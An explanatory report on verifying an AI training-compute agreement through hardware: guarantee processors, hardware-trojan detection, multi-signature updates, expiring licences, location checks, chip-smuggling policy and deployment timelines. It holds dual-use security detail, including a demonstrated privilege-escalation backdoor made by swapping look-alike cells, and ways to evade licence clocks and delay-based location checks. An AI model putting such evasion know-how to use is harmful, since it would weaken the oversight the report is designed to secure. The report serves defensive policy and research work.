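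For the 28-nanometre chip, the new method took about a day of computing on a laptop and two to four hours of manual review. These figures exclude preparing and photographing the chip, which requires expensive equipment and many hours of skilled work. Dorschel and colleagues don't say how much this costs. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) cites an estimate that photographing the contact layer, which joins the transistors to the wiring, costs 16 times as much as photographing a metal wiring layer.

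### Changes that the pictures don't show

A careful attacker would swap cells that look alike, but the 2023 experiment didn't use the swaps that are hardest to see. In the 28-nanometre library, Dorschel and colleagues found five pairs of cells with different functions but identical via patterns. One pair was an inverter, which turns a 1 into a 0, and a buffer, which passes on the 1 unchanged.

They used such swaps to design a backdoor in Ibex, the processor in OpenTitan. Changing two cells in a 28-nanometre version, or three in a 65-nanometre version, made the processor treat every program as fully privileged. Any program could then read secret keys or bypass secure boot. The researchers didn't manufacture the altered chips. A program that tried a forbidden operation would reveal this simple backdoor. One that waited for a trigger would be harder to discover but would require more changes.

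Sharper pictures can't distinguish identical patterns, and examining more chips won't help if every altered chip looks correct. Designers can avoid the problem by not using the confusable cells. An attacker could still insert one, but it would no longer look like the cell it replaced. Excluding the nine cell types in the five pairs increased the area of the 28-nanometre design by 0.013% and its power use by 0.022%. A jointly designed chip should clearly exclude such cells.

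A foundry that answers to the Prover's government is harder to defend against. Dorschel and colleagues assume that the original design contains nothing malicious and that the attacker only swaps standard-library cells. They think no practical defence exists against an attacker with essentially unlimited control of manufacturing. Such an attacker could change a transistor's doping, the small amounts of added elements that determine its electrical behaviour, without changing the transistor's shape. Some microscope techniques can reveal doping changes, but using them across a whole chip would probably be expensive and difficult.

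Electrical tests can also provide evidence by comparing a chip's power use or timing with that of a reference chip known to be free of trojans. *COVERT* (2026) notes that existing detection methods need such a reference chip, access to the design, or changes to the design, and that the buyer of a commercial chip has none of these options. An agreement could give the Verifier access to the design, but a trustworthy reference chip is hard to obtain if both states suspect the factory. Building a test circuit into the chip doesn't solve this, because the foundry could alter that circuit too.

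### Why a small processor is easier to check

Leading AI accelerators have tens of billions of transistors and use processes much smaller than 28 nanometres, so these experiments don't show that inspectors could verify such a chip. Dorschel and colleagues expect cells to become harder to distinguish as they shrink. The average similarity score they measured was between 0.35 and 0.37 for the three older libraries and 0.50 at 28 nanometres. But they studied only one library of each size, so this is weak evidence of a general trend.

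The number of false alarms could also become unmanageable. If an accelerator had 1,000 times as many cells as the 28-nanometre test chip and produced false alarms at the same rate, inspectors would have 91,000 to review. At one minute each, that would take about 1,500 hours per chip. The earlier example, in which the Prover had altered 0.8% of its chips, required a sample of about 380 chips. Reviewing the false alarms from the whole sample would take almost 290 person-years.

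Modern chips also have up to 100 layers. Baker and colleagues suggest working on many copies at once, stripping each down to a different layer, and using microscopes with several beams. This would save time but cost more and destroy more chips. The Verifier would then have to confirm that the layout matches the published code. Rerunning the design software may not produce the same layout, and a run for a modern design can occupy 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores. Baker and colleagues list automating this check as an open problem.

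Chips need inspection even when they are carefully laid out. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* describes a contest in which 23 chip designers, working in four teams, defended 7-nanometre designs against three attackers. Even the highly optimised layouts had weaknesses the attackers could exploit. The contest took place before manufacture, so it tested how well designers could prevent trojans, not whether inspectors could find them in silicon.

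A small guarantee processor is a more realistic target for inspection. Its designers could use a 28-nanometre or older process, leave out cells that are easily confused with each other, and publish the whole layout. Destroying samples would also be cheaper, since 380 accelerators at $30,000 each would cost about $11 million and small security chips should cost far less. If an interlock recorded the data entering and leaving each accelerator, the Verifier wouldn't need to photograph the accelerator.

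The disadvantage of a processor made with an older manufacturing process is that it might be too slow to recompute as much as Petrie and Aarne propose, or to keep up with a fast network. It could check fewer calculations, which would still expose a large false declaration if the samples were random. For the example agreement, a slower processor that both states can inspect seems better than a fast one that neither fully understands.

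### Programmable chips and majority votes

The states could also make it harder for a foundry to know what to sabotage by using field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), which are chips whose circuits the user configures after manufacture. The foundry produces a regular grid of logic blocks without knowing which block will later count FLOP or hold a key. Petrie and Aarne point out that the regular structure may be easier to inspect, and that the states could use different configurations with the same function, which would defeat many trojans. The states would still need to check the permanent circuits that load the configuration.

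Another option, as in the trusted cluster, is to run the same program on three processors from different manufacturers and compare the answers. Suppose each processor has an independent 10% chance of being compromised, and a compromised processor can approve forbidden work or block permitted work.

| Rule for approving work | Chance that forbidden work could pass | Chance that permitted work could fail |
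|---|---|---|
| One processor decides | 10% | 10% |
| All three must approve | 0.1% | 27% |
| Two of three must approve | 2.8% | 2.8% |

Requiring all three processors to agree protects the Verifier well but makes sabotage easier, which would worry the Prover. A majority vote reduces both risks. Forbidden work then passes only if at least two processors are compromised. If each has an independent 10% chance of being compromised, the probability of this is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%.

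These figures assume that the failures are independent. Processors from different companies may come from the same foundry or contain the same bought-in component. If each rival supplies one processor and neither trusts the other's, the manufacturer of the remaining processor effectively decides every dispute. Both states would also have to trust the circuit that compares the answers, although it could be very simple.

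Voting doesn't stop one of the processors from copying the Prover's secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest physically limiting what monitoring devices can send and, where possible, disconnecting them from the internet. This would also make it hard for the Verifier to order many devices to fail at once. But a trojan triggered by the processor's own clock could still act on a chosen date without receiving any message.

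### What a formal proof can rule out

Three processors that work as designed will all give the same wrong answer if they run the same faulty program. Formal verification can find or exclude such faults by proving mathematically that a program satisfies a stated rule for every possible input, whereas ordinary tests cover only the inputs that someone tries.

Dalrymple cites HACMS, a project that the US defence research agency DARPA ran from 2013 to 2017, as proof that people can write software with no exploitable bugs. He argues that in software a sufficiently capable defender can always beat the attacker. His talk presents no test results from the project, and he excludes attacks through the supply chain, electromagnetic signals or physical access. HACMS therefore supports the case for proving the guarantee processor's software correct, but doesn't show that a state could trust the processor's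 silicon.

His claim is also broader than a proof alone can establish. Suppose engineers prove that a program never signs a certificate for a run above 10²⁵ FLOP. If another part of the program undercounts the FLOP, the program can satisfy that rule and still approve a forbidden run. The proof also holds only if the processor carries out instructions correctly. On the altered version of Ibex, another program could interfere with perfectly verified software.

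Proofs are most practical for small programs. Baker and colleagues note that some hypervisors have tens of thousands of lines of code, while the Linux operating system has millions. The operating system seL4 has had a formal proof of correctness since 2009, but it still needs verified drivers to control Nvidia's chips. Dalrymple expects producing them to take a lot of work, though AI might do some of it.

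Engineers can apply the same methods to hardware designs. *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs* (2025) explains that these methods give strong guarantees when the specification is precise and complete, but are hard to apply to large designs and can miss trojans that don't violate any stated rule. The difficulty with large designs is another reason to keep the guarantee processor small.

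### Why manufacturers keep designs secret

All of these checks work better if inspectors can see the design, but chip companies have good commercial reasons not to show it. A complete layout would help competitors and could help attackers find flaws. Even OpenTitan reserves some material for paying members, including documents on integration and certification. Its published code also isn't a complete layout, because the layout depends on the foundry's cells.

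Inspectors don't need all of the foundry's secrets. Dorschel and colleagues worked out what each cell looks like from photographs of finished chips, but they still needed a layout giving the type and position of every cell. A manufacturer would therefore have to disclose at least that layout for the part under inspection.

Baker and colleagues suggest that companies might accept more disclosure if it increased confidence in their products. They add that thieves have reportedly already obtained much of the leading AI chip technology, so disclosure might harm the companies less than it seems. The Verifier could instead analyse a secret design inside a protected computer that reveals only the result. But both sides would first need a computer they trusted, which is the problem they are trying to solve.

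The easiest compromise is to publish the designs of the security components and keep the rest of the accelerator secret. Manufacturers may accept this, but it makes the connections between the open and secret parts especially important.

### Chips that disappear before anyone protects them

Even a perfect guarantee processor is useless if the Prover removes accelerators from the supply chain before anyone attaches one. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) describes a reported case in which a smuggler bought 2,400 AI chips from a reseller through a Malaysian shell company. The smuggler put them in a data centre in Malaysia so that inspectors would see nothing wrong, and the chips then went to China. At the rate assumed for the example training run, 2,400 chips could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in about 120 days.

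Baker and colleagues propose tracking the owners and locations of randomly chosen chips from manufacture to destruction, perhaps with an exemption for people who own only a few. Inspectors could use cameras and hard-to-copy identifiers. The Malaysian case shows why one visit isn't enough, since the chips were in the right place when the inspectors came. The Verifier would have to return with little warning and check the same identifiers.

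The count also has to start at the factory. Every factory produces some defective dies, and a dishonest manufacturer could report working dies as scrap. If a factory made a million dies and overstated its failures by one percentage point, 10,000 working dies would be missing from the records, more than three times the number needed for the example run. Inspectors would need to test some of the rejected dies and watch the factory destroy them.

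If a guarantee processor is built into the accelerator's die, a foundry would need different masks to leave it out. If the guarantee processor is a separate device, such as a modified network card, both states would have to track the accelerators from the factory until they are sealed into protected trays. Chips sold before the agreement have no such tracking record. Baker and colleagues think inspectors could later find out who owns many of these chips and where they are, but knowing where a chip is now doesn't show whether anyone has already altered it.

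## Who controls updates, licences and remote shutdown

Even if inspectors confirm that a guarantee processor is sound at installation, its software will soon have to change. Programmers will find bugs, developers will invent training methods that the old rules don't describe, and the states may want to lower the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold as training becomes more efficient. Aarne and Petrie expect the software to need changes just to keep carrying out what the states originally agreed.

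Whoever can change the software has power over the chips, because an update could make them leak secrets, slow down or stop working. For most chips today, the manufacturer has this power through secure boot. Two rival states are unlikely to accept that arrangement if the manufacturer answers to one of them.

### Updates that need several signatures

The states could share the power by requiring *k* out of *n* signatures. In the version Petrie and Aarne describe, the guarantee processor stores a list of public keys. When an update arrives, the processor hashes the file and checks each signature against the list. It ignores unknown signers, counts each signer only once, and accepts the update once it finds *k* valid signatures.

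Forcing a change therefore takes *k* votes. Blocking one takes *n* − *k* + 1, because the remaining votes are then one short. (Aarne and Petrie give *n* − *k*, which is one too few. If an update needs four of five signatures and one state refuses, the other four can still pass it.)

Suppose the two rivals, A and B, share control with three other states.

| Votes | Signatures needed | Who can force a change | Who can block a change |
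|---|---|---|---|
| One each | 3 of 5 | Any three states | Any three states |
| One each | 4 of 5 | Any four states | Any two states |
| One each | 5 of 5 | Only all five together | Any one state |
| A and B have three each, the others one each | 7 of 9 | A and B with at least one other state | A alone, B alone, or the other three together |

If three of five signatures were enough, the three smaller states could impose a rule that both rivals rejected. If four were required, the rivals could block a rule together, but neither could block one alone. B and the smaller states could then pass a rule that slowed down a type of chip only A uses. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect major states to insist on a veto. The 7-of-9 arrangement gives A and B a veto each but stops them from rewriting the rules between themselves.

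Vetoes make it harder to abuse the system, but also harder to respond to a new danger. They also let the state most willing to take risks limit how strict the rules can become. Under a 4-of-5 rule, a thief would need to steal four keys to take control, but losing two would make it impossible to update the software.

Petrie and Aarne suggest that different changes could need different majorities, such as a large one to replace the whole system and a smaller one to adjust a number within an agreed range. An update can also change who signs future updates. If updates need signatures from four of five states, four states could remove the fifth unless changing the list of signers required all five signatures.

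Secret updates are another problem. Anyone can prove that a state signed an update by producing the signature, but it is much harder to show that the state didn't sign a second one. Petrie and Aarne think showing this would probably require evidence from every device that holds the state's signing key.

### Licences that expire

If the guarantee processor only produces reports, updates can be voluntary, because each report includes the version of the rules in use and the Verifier can object to an old one. But if the chips have to enforce a new rule, an operator could avoid it by never installing the update.

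Expiring licences would prevent this. A licence is a signed file that lets a particular chip run until a certain date and sets the oldest software version the chip may run. The guarantee processor stops the chip if the date has passed or the software is older than the licence allows.

The chip doesn't need an internet connection to receive a licence. An operator could bring the file into the building on a memory stick, and the guarantee processor would check the signature, date and version by itself. For frequent renewals, Petrie and Aarne suggest a data diode, which would let licences in without letting secrets out. Even if the chip is offline, the issuer can shut it down remotely by not sending the next licence.

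The length of a licence limits how quickly a new rule can take effect. If a chip receives a three-month licence the day before the states agree on a new rule, it can keep running under the old rules for almost three months. The table shows how much computing 100,000 chips could do in that time, at the rate assumed for the example training run.

| Licence length | Possible work under the old rule | Licences needed per year |
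|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP | about 400,000 |
| 30 days | 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP | about 1.2 million |
| 7 days | 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP | about 5.2 million |
| 1 day | 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 36.5 million |

Only the one-day licence keeps this amount below the agreement's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Computers could issue one-day licences automatically, but a fault in the issuing system would stop every chip within a day.

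The chip also needs a clock that its owner can't turn back, or a circuit that counts the chip's processing cycles. The counter doesn't advance while the chip is off, so an operator could leave chips switched off for two months of a three-month licence and save that time for later. Petrie and Aarne suggest usage reports to reduce this risk.

### When the signers can't agree

In the basic scheme that Aarne and Petrie describe, each version of the rules expires and all the approving states must sign the next one. Without a fallback, a failed negotiation would stop every chip, so one state could threaten to withhold its signature unless the others made concessions. The threat would be especially strong from a state that had secretly bypassed the restrictions on its own chips.

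The scheme therefore lets some of the states, such as a majority, extend the existing version. Requiring too few signatures would be risky, though. If one signature is enough, a state can publicly agree to a stricter rule but secretly extend the old one for some of its own data centres. If an extension needs signatures from two of three states, two can combine to threaten the third.

The chips could report which version they are running and refuse to go back to an older one. However, a state could claim that some chips had been lost in transit and keep using them under the old rules. Aarne and Petrie also propose keeping each state's signing key inside a guarantee processor that would number everything it signs and refuse to sign two versions for the same period. They leave the details to further research.

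Another safeguard is a fallback ruleset that nobody can revoke. A chip whose licence had expired would switch to these stricter rules instead of shutting down. It might still run models that had already passed safety tests, or do any work in a small cluster with a slow outside connection. A hospital that depended on an approved model could then keep using it during a dispute between governments.

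The fallback's limits are hard to choose. If it cut each chip to a tenth of its speed, 100,000 chips could still perform 10²⁵ FLOP in 29 days. Limiting the size of the cluster works better, because a cluster of 72 chips at full speed would need about 11 years. But a very strict fallback would give the owner little protection. Petrie and Aarne also warn that nobody could fix a security flaw in the fallback without the users' cooperation, since a version that outsiders could replace would no longer be irrevocable.

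### Reporting a violation or preventing it

Attestation leaves any response to governments, whereas locking makes the chip itself refuse forbidden work, or all work if its licence has expired.

The best argument for locking is that it can disable chips that inspectors can't find. Suppose the Prover reports 3,000 chips lost in a shipwreck and secretly installs them in a bunker. Attestation can show only that the chips have stopped reporting. If the chips need licences, the issuers can stop renewing the licences, and the Prover loses nothing if it was telling the truth. Locks would also slow a state's departure from the agreement. Because the state couldn't rewrite the rules in its existing chips, it would have to break the locks or manufacture new chips, which would give its rival time to react.

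These benefits apply only to chips with working locks. A Prover could ignore the licences if it had learned to defeat the enclosures, or had diverted chips before they were fitted with guarantee processors.

The first argument against locking chips is that it enables coercion. If a government's chips need foreign signatures to run, whoever issues those signatures has leverage over its economy and perhaps its armed forces. An attacker who stole enough keys, or found a bug in the licensing software, might be able to shut down chips across a country. Governments could also use licences against their own citizens, for example by refusing one to a critic's company.

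Locks might even make an agreement less stable. Aarne and Petrie imagine a state that bypasses the locks on its own chips and then refuses to sign any change to the rules, leaving its rival's chips bound by the existing ones. If the agreement relied on attestation instead, the rival could respond as soon as it detected the violation.

In a simplified version of their model, each state values keeping the present balance of power at 1, winning an AI race at 1.5, and both defeat and catastrophe at 0. If the first state to break the agreement has a 75% chance of winning, cheating is worth 0.75 × 1.5 = 1.125 before accounting for the risk of a catastrophe that would ruin both sides. Staying in the agreement is the better choice if that risk is more than about 11%. Aarne and Petrie give a figure of about 10%. If locks held the rival back long enough to raise the cheat's chance of winning to 90%,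 the risk would have to exceed about 26% for staying to be better.

The values are invented, but the direction of the effect is plausible. Aarne and Petrie conclude that attestation would probably be more stable, as long as it addresses the dangers that led to the agreement. They would change their minds if a state could gain a decisive advantage by breaking the rules for only a few hours, which they don't currently find plausible.

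They propose several safeguards for states that want locks anyway:

- Only specialised AI chips would have them, and personal devices would not.
- A licence from any one of several major states would be enough, so all of them would have to refuse before a chip stopped.
- National laws or constitutions could limit the system to genuine threats to international security.
- A region lock could stop chips outside a permitted area without letting anyone single out a particular owner's chips.

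Letting several states issue licences protects against coercion but makes the lock less effective at restraining those states, because each could license its own hidden chips. A region lock avoids this problem only if the Prover doesn't control the servers that confirm the chip's location.

### How a signal's delay limits a chip's distance

The United States is already considering location checks for exported chips, to catch smugglers. These checks are the closest thing in current policy to the controls an AI agreement might use.

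In a delay-based check, a trusted server sends a random number to the chip, which signs it and sends it back. Nothing travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives after a time *t*, the chip's distance *d* from the server satisfies

*d* ≤ *ct*/2,

where *c* is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres a second. The 2 is there because the signal has to make the journey twice.

If a server in Singapore receives a chip's reply within 10 milliseconds of sending a request, the chip is within 1,500 kilometres, so it can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away. A 20-millisecond reply gives a limit of 3,000 kilometres, which doesn't rule out Shenzhen, though the chip could also be close to the server on a slow network. An owner can delay the reply to make a chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer. The calculation should use the full speed of light, even though signals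 in optical fibre travel at only about two-thirds of that speed, because a smuggler might use a faster radio link.

According to IAPS's 2024 study *Location Verification for AI Chips*, it is feasible and relatively cheap to add such checks with software alone, and delay is harder to fake than a GPS position, though much less precise. But the check depends on the chip's signing key. Someone who extracted the key, as in the TEE.fail attack, could put it in a small computer near the server and move the AI chip anywhere.

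An agreement would need to locate chips more precisely than export controls do. Each millisecond that a chip spends preparing its reply adds 150 kilometres to the upper limit on its distance from the server. The whole exchange would have to take less than a tenth of a millisecond to establish that the chip is within 15 kilometres. The Verifier would therefore need a trusted server close to each declared data centre, on the Prover's territory. The check would still not show what the chip was computing.

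### CSET's comparison

In *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), Jacob Feldgoise explains a report on location checks that he wrote with two colleagues at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. One estimate cited there is that more than 450,000 advanced AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. At the rate assumed for the example training run, that many chips could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in about 15 hours. The smuggling estimate is very uncertain because investigators know only about the cases they have detected.

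CSET researchers compared physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation by whether each was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and delay-based checks met all four criteria. The others fell short on security.

They then compared the costs of the two methods in more than 10 million simulated scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than delay-based checks. This is good evidence that delay-based checks are cheaper under the researchers' assumptions, but a simulation can't show how real smugglers would adapt. Feldgoise also says delay-based checks have serious limitations and recommends inspections to follow up on suspicious results.

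The benefit is harder to estimate than the cost. Location checks could give investigators leads and force smugglers to spend money on avoiding detection, but Feldgoise says nobody can know exactly how much smuggling this would deter. Export officials want to disrupt large smuggling operations and can tolerate some losses. The Verifier in the example has a harder task, because it would have to notice a few thousand missing chips and its opponent would be a government.

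### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia already offers some of the necessary technology. Its Fleet Intelligence software uses server data and communication delays to assess where GPUs are, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Converge Digest's *NVIDIA’s New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (May 2026) described it as a free service for monitoring the health and integrity of large groups of GPUs.

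On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, as Martin reported in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. The software currently covers more than 100,000 GPUs, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Nvidia also plans to inspect some shipments after delivery, but it hasn't said what will happen to customers who don't comply.

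The Chip Security Act would make such checks a legal requirement. Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster introduced it in May 2025. In early December 2026, it received the last approval needed for inclusion in the final version of the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, as it has done every year for half a century.

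Under the Chip Security Act, the Commerce Department would have to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Chipmakers would also have to notify the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users (The Standard, *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*). The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 gave the department up to a year to impose the tracking or monitoring requirement and accepted periodic on-site audits as a possible mechanism. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) rightly objects that an owner who can predict an audit can move the evidence first.

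The industry's position on feasibility has shifted. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster later said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). He had nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't comment. Nvidia's decision to make Fleet Intelligence compulsory for some customers is better evidence that at least basic tracking works.

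The Chip Security Act deals with reporting rather than locking. Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, claims that it forbids kill switches. But the clause it quotes only bars interpreting the act as requiring one. This protection is weaker because a manufacturer could still add a kill switch voluntarily, and a later law could still require one.

### China's questions about the H20

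Chinese officials raised the possibility of remote shutdown soon after the bill appeared. On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip the company had designed to comply with US export limits. In its statement, which Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) gives in English, the regulator mentioned American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions and said US experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. It told Nvidia to explain the risks of backdoors in the H20 and submit supporting documents.

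The statement named no experts and described no tests of the chip, so it isn't evidence that the H20 had a backdoor. Nvidia said its chips have no backdoors that would give anyone "a remote way to access or control them" (quoted in Tang, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops*, 2025).

Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argued that a built-in kill switch would be a permanent flaw that hackers could exploit. It cited the Clipper Chip, which the US government introduced in 1993 to encrypt users' messages while giving officials a way to read them. Researchers found basic flaws in the chip, and its existence made users less confident in the security of their systems. Nvidia contrasted such hardware with optional software that customers control. Its 2026 rule for neoclouds is harder to reconcile with that distinction, because those customers can no longer refuse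 the software.

By 12 August, despite Nvidia's denial, Chinese authorities had discouraged a range of companies from using the H20, especially for government or national security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). Security may not have been their only motive, since avoiding Nvidia's chips also helps Chinese manufacturers. But even a government with no commercial motive couldn't have confirmed the denial, because the chip's design is closed.

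A mechanism for the example agreement would have to avoid that position. Both states would need to know about it in advance, inspect its design and apply it to their own chips as well as their rival's. Nvidia objects that a switch would put control in one party's hands and that attackers might find a flaw in it. Requiring several signers would address the first objection but not the second. The safest way to address the second is to leave out the switch, which the agreement doesn't need because it requires only evidence about past training runs.

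The two states could therefore begin with guarantee processors that only report, send every report through the chip's owner, and accept an update only if both governments have signed it, which would give each a veto. If they couldn't agree on an update, the existing software would keep running and both sides would still receive reports, although a bug might remain unfixed until they settled the dispute. If the chips instead needed expiring licences that both governments had to sign, a failed negotiation would stop the chips in both countries.

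## How long the hardware takes, and when research must start

Governments can't buy guarantee processors yet. Engineers would have to finish the design, chipmakers would have to build it into their products, and data centres would have to replace their existing chips. Petrie and Aarne estimated in April 2025 how long this would take.

### Replacing the chips

They allow 1 to 4 years to change all the leading accelerator designs. This is a rough guess because Nvidia doesn't publish its engineering schedules, although some sources say a major change takes about three years from design to rollout. After the new chips go on sale, they allow another 2.7 to 3.9 years for the older ones to lose their value for developing leading models. This range comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years, so if manufacturers started in January 2027, the transition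 would finish between September 2030 and November 2034.

The replacement time depends on how quickly the world's stock of AI chips grows. Epoch AI found that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips was doubling every 10 months. If every new chip had a guarantee processor, the share of computing power without one after *t* months would be

*s* = 2^(−*t*/*d*),

where *d* is the doubling time in months. With *d* = 10, the share falls to 11% after 2.7 years and 4% after 3.9 years. If growth slowed, it would take longer to reach the same shares.

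| Doubling time | Replacement | Total with design changes | Finish after a January 2027 start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 months | 2.7–3.9 years | 3.7–7.9 years | Late 2030 to late 2034 |
| 15 months | 4.1–5.9 years | 5.1–9.9 years | Early 2032 to late 2036 |
| 20 months | 5.4–7.8 years | 6.4–11.8 years | Mid-2033 to late 2038 |

Petrie and Aarne doubt that the growth can continue past 2030, because the chips would start to need a significant fraction of all electricity. An agreement could also slow the growth. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, two of which would cap chip production. Those caps would also limit the supply of new chips needed for verification.

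Older chips keep working after the growth of the largest training runs makes them less valuable for leading models. The example agreement's threshold is fixed, so the 2,900 H100s in the example run can reach it however old they are. The Verifier would need other evidence about these chips until they wore out or somebody dismantled them.

The estimate also counts from the day a manufacturer begins work. IFP's proposed three-year programme would end with a prototype, which industry would then develop into a product. If chipmakers waited for that prototype, full replacement would take 6.7 to 10.9 years from the start of the programme. A programme that began in January 2027 would therefore lead to full replacement between late 2033 and late 2037. Chipmakers that took part from the beginning could save much of that time.

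Ansari similarly estimates 18 months to 4 years for development and another 4 years for widespread deployment, or 5.5 to 8 years in all. But this estimate comes from the 2024 CNAS report *Secure, Governable Chips*, which Aarne helped to write, so the similarity between the two estimates is weak evidence that either is right.

### Adding equipment to existing chips

Retrofitting could be much faster. Petrie and Aarne think that if flexHEG is easy to integrate with modern hardware, operators could deploy it within 2 to 4 years through a firmware update or an added component, such as a modified network card. A project that began in January 2027 would then finish between January 2029 and January 2031. If integration proved difficult, operators would have to wait for new accelerators.

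Retrofitting would also suit a country that isn't allowed to buy Nvidia's newest chips. But an added component is easier to detach than a built-in one, and the accelerators would need protection until the component arrived.

Some parts could be ready sooner. Petrie and Aarne expect a tamper-evident enclosure for existing data centres to take 1 to 3 years. Cankaya designed his network taps and trusted cluster so that operators could install them quickly, but engineers would first have to develop and test the complete system.

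### People, money and the 2027 goal

Petrie and Aarne divide the research into four projects.

| Project | Main work | Person-years |
|---|---|---|
| Tamper-evident enclosure | Adapt existing seals, locks and cameras to AI servers | 2–10 |
| Guarantee processor | Study existing network cards (2–4) and design an open processor (10–40) | 12–44 |
| Compute graph | Create the description language and checks (about 20) and translation tools (about 4) | about 24 |
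| Automatic checking | Write checks for basic rules (4) and explore more sophisticated ones (at least 10) | at least 14 |

Together, the four projects would take an estimated 52 to 92 person-years, or more if the sophisticated rules prove difficult. By one optimistic count that IFP reported in August 2026, barely 50 people in the world work on technical AI verification. If all of them joined, the projects would take at least one to two years, and probably longer because they have other work and a chip designer can't replace a mathematician. Each project also depends on the one before it, although many parts can proceed at the same time. The estimates exclude the work of combining the results into a working system.

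Petrie and Aarne suggest a budget of $10 million to $100 million. If the work took 52 person-years, $10 million would cover about $190,000 per person-year, with nothing left for equipment. IFP says that a single rack of leading AI hardware can cost over $3 million, and that an ideal cluster for building prototypes might cost tens of millions. The lower end of the budget therefore looks unrealistic unless companies lend the hardware. Even $100 million is less than 0.1% of the $120 billion that Baker and colleagues estimate it would cost to replace 4 million H100s.

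The flexHEG plan aimed for large-scale deployment by 2027. Companies had planned enormous data centres for 2025 to 2030, and Petrie and Aarne thought developers might still be using the machines in them after 2030. But by their own estimate, even a well-funded retrofitting project that started in April 2025, when they published the plan, would have reached deployment between April 2027 and April 2029.

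As of December 2026, the field has only reached small pilots. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI* describes a system the company is building on a rack of Nvidia H200s, which combines network taps with reruns of sampled work. Lucid Computing is running its testbed of H100 servers. IFP says most of the promising verification technologies aren't yet working prototypes. A complete flexHEG system therefore can't meet the 2027 goal, but operators could still install seals or power meters at some sites that year.

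### Readiness ratings

Ansari rates 20 proposed mechanisms on a four-point scale based on technology readiness levels (TRLs), which run from 1 for a basic idea to 9 for a proven product. Where sources disagree, he uses the more cautious rating.

| Rating | TRL | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | 7–9 | Working prototypes or products exist | Cloud companies' billing and usage records; coarse power monitoring |
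| Near-term | 4–6 | Engineers still have work to do, but no basic research | Identity checks on cloud customers; power monitoring combined with other signals to recognise AI work |
| Requires R&D | 2–3 | Plausible, but without a working prototype | Counting FLOP on the chip |
| Speculative | 1 | An idea without a clear way to build it | None of the five monitoring methods |

The mechanisms a treaty needs most are the least mature. Ansari lists on-chip FLOP counting, cryptographic proof of training and enforcement built into hardware. A cloud company's billing records are available now, but a Prover state could order the company to falsify them.

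Ratings can also change if the operator tries to cheat. Software that recognises AI training has reached 95% accuracy across ten model designs, and Ansari rates it as deployable where operators cooperate. He rates a version that could withstand deliberate evasion as near-term. That seems optimistic for use against a state, because Rahman and Tajdari's software had trouble with disguised training.

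If IFP's programme met its target, the hardware would move from "requires R&D" to "near-term" on Ansari's scale but would still not be ready to install.

### Working backwards from a date of need

The case for starting research now depends on when governments might want an agreement. They might want one, for example, if AI systems take over AI research, because capabilities might then improve faster than governments or safety researchers could respond.

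Forecasts of when AI research will be fully automated disagree. According to IFP, leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect it by 2028. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, estimated with a simple forecasting model that AI will be able to do over 99% of the tasks by 2032. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites independent experts whose median dates range from 2028 to 2033. IFP notes that Anthropic's own tests suggest its recent models have started a faster trend, while Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent speedup as of August 2026. None of these is a forecast of danger, and full automation might only keep progress going at its present rate.

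The dates in the table come from subtracting Petrie and Aarne's estimates from January of each year. The earlier date in each range assumes slow work, and the later one assumes fast work. The last row is for readers who think all these forecasts are much too early.

| Needed by January | Basis | Latest start for retrofitting | Latest start for replacing the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | Company leaders | January 2024 to January 2026 | February 2020 to April 2024 |
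| 2030 | Between the forecasts | January 2026 to January 2028 | February 2022 to April 2026 |
| 2032 | METR | January 2028 to January 2030 | February 2024 to April 2028 |
| 2033 | Latest expert median | January 2029 to January 2031 | February 2025 to April 2029 |
| 2040 | Illustration only | January 2036 to January 2038 | February 2032 to April 2036 |

It is already too late to develop either for an agreement in 2028. The two states would have to rely on inspectors, intelligence, ordinary power meters and the Confidential Computing features of existing chips. Tamper-evident enclosures might be available at a few sites if development went very well.

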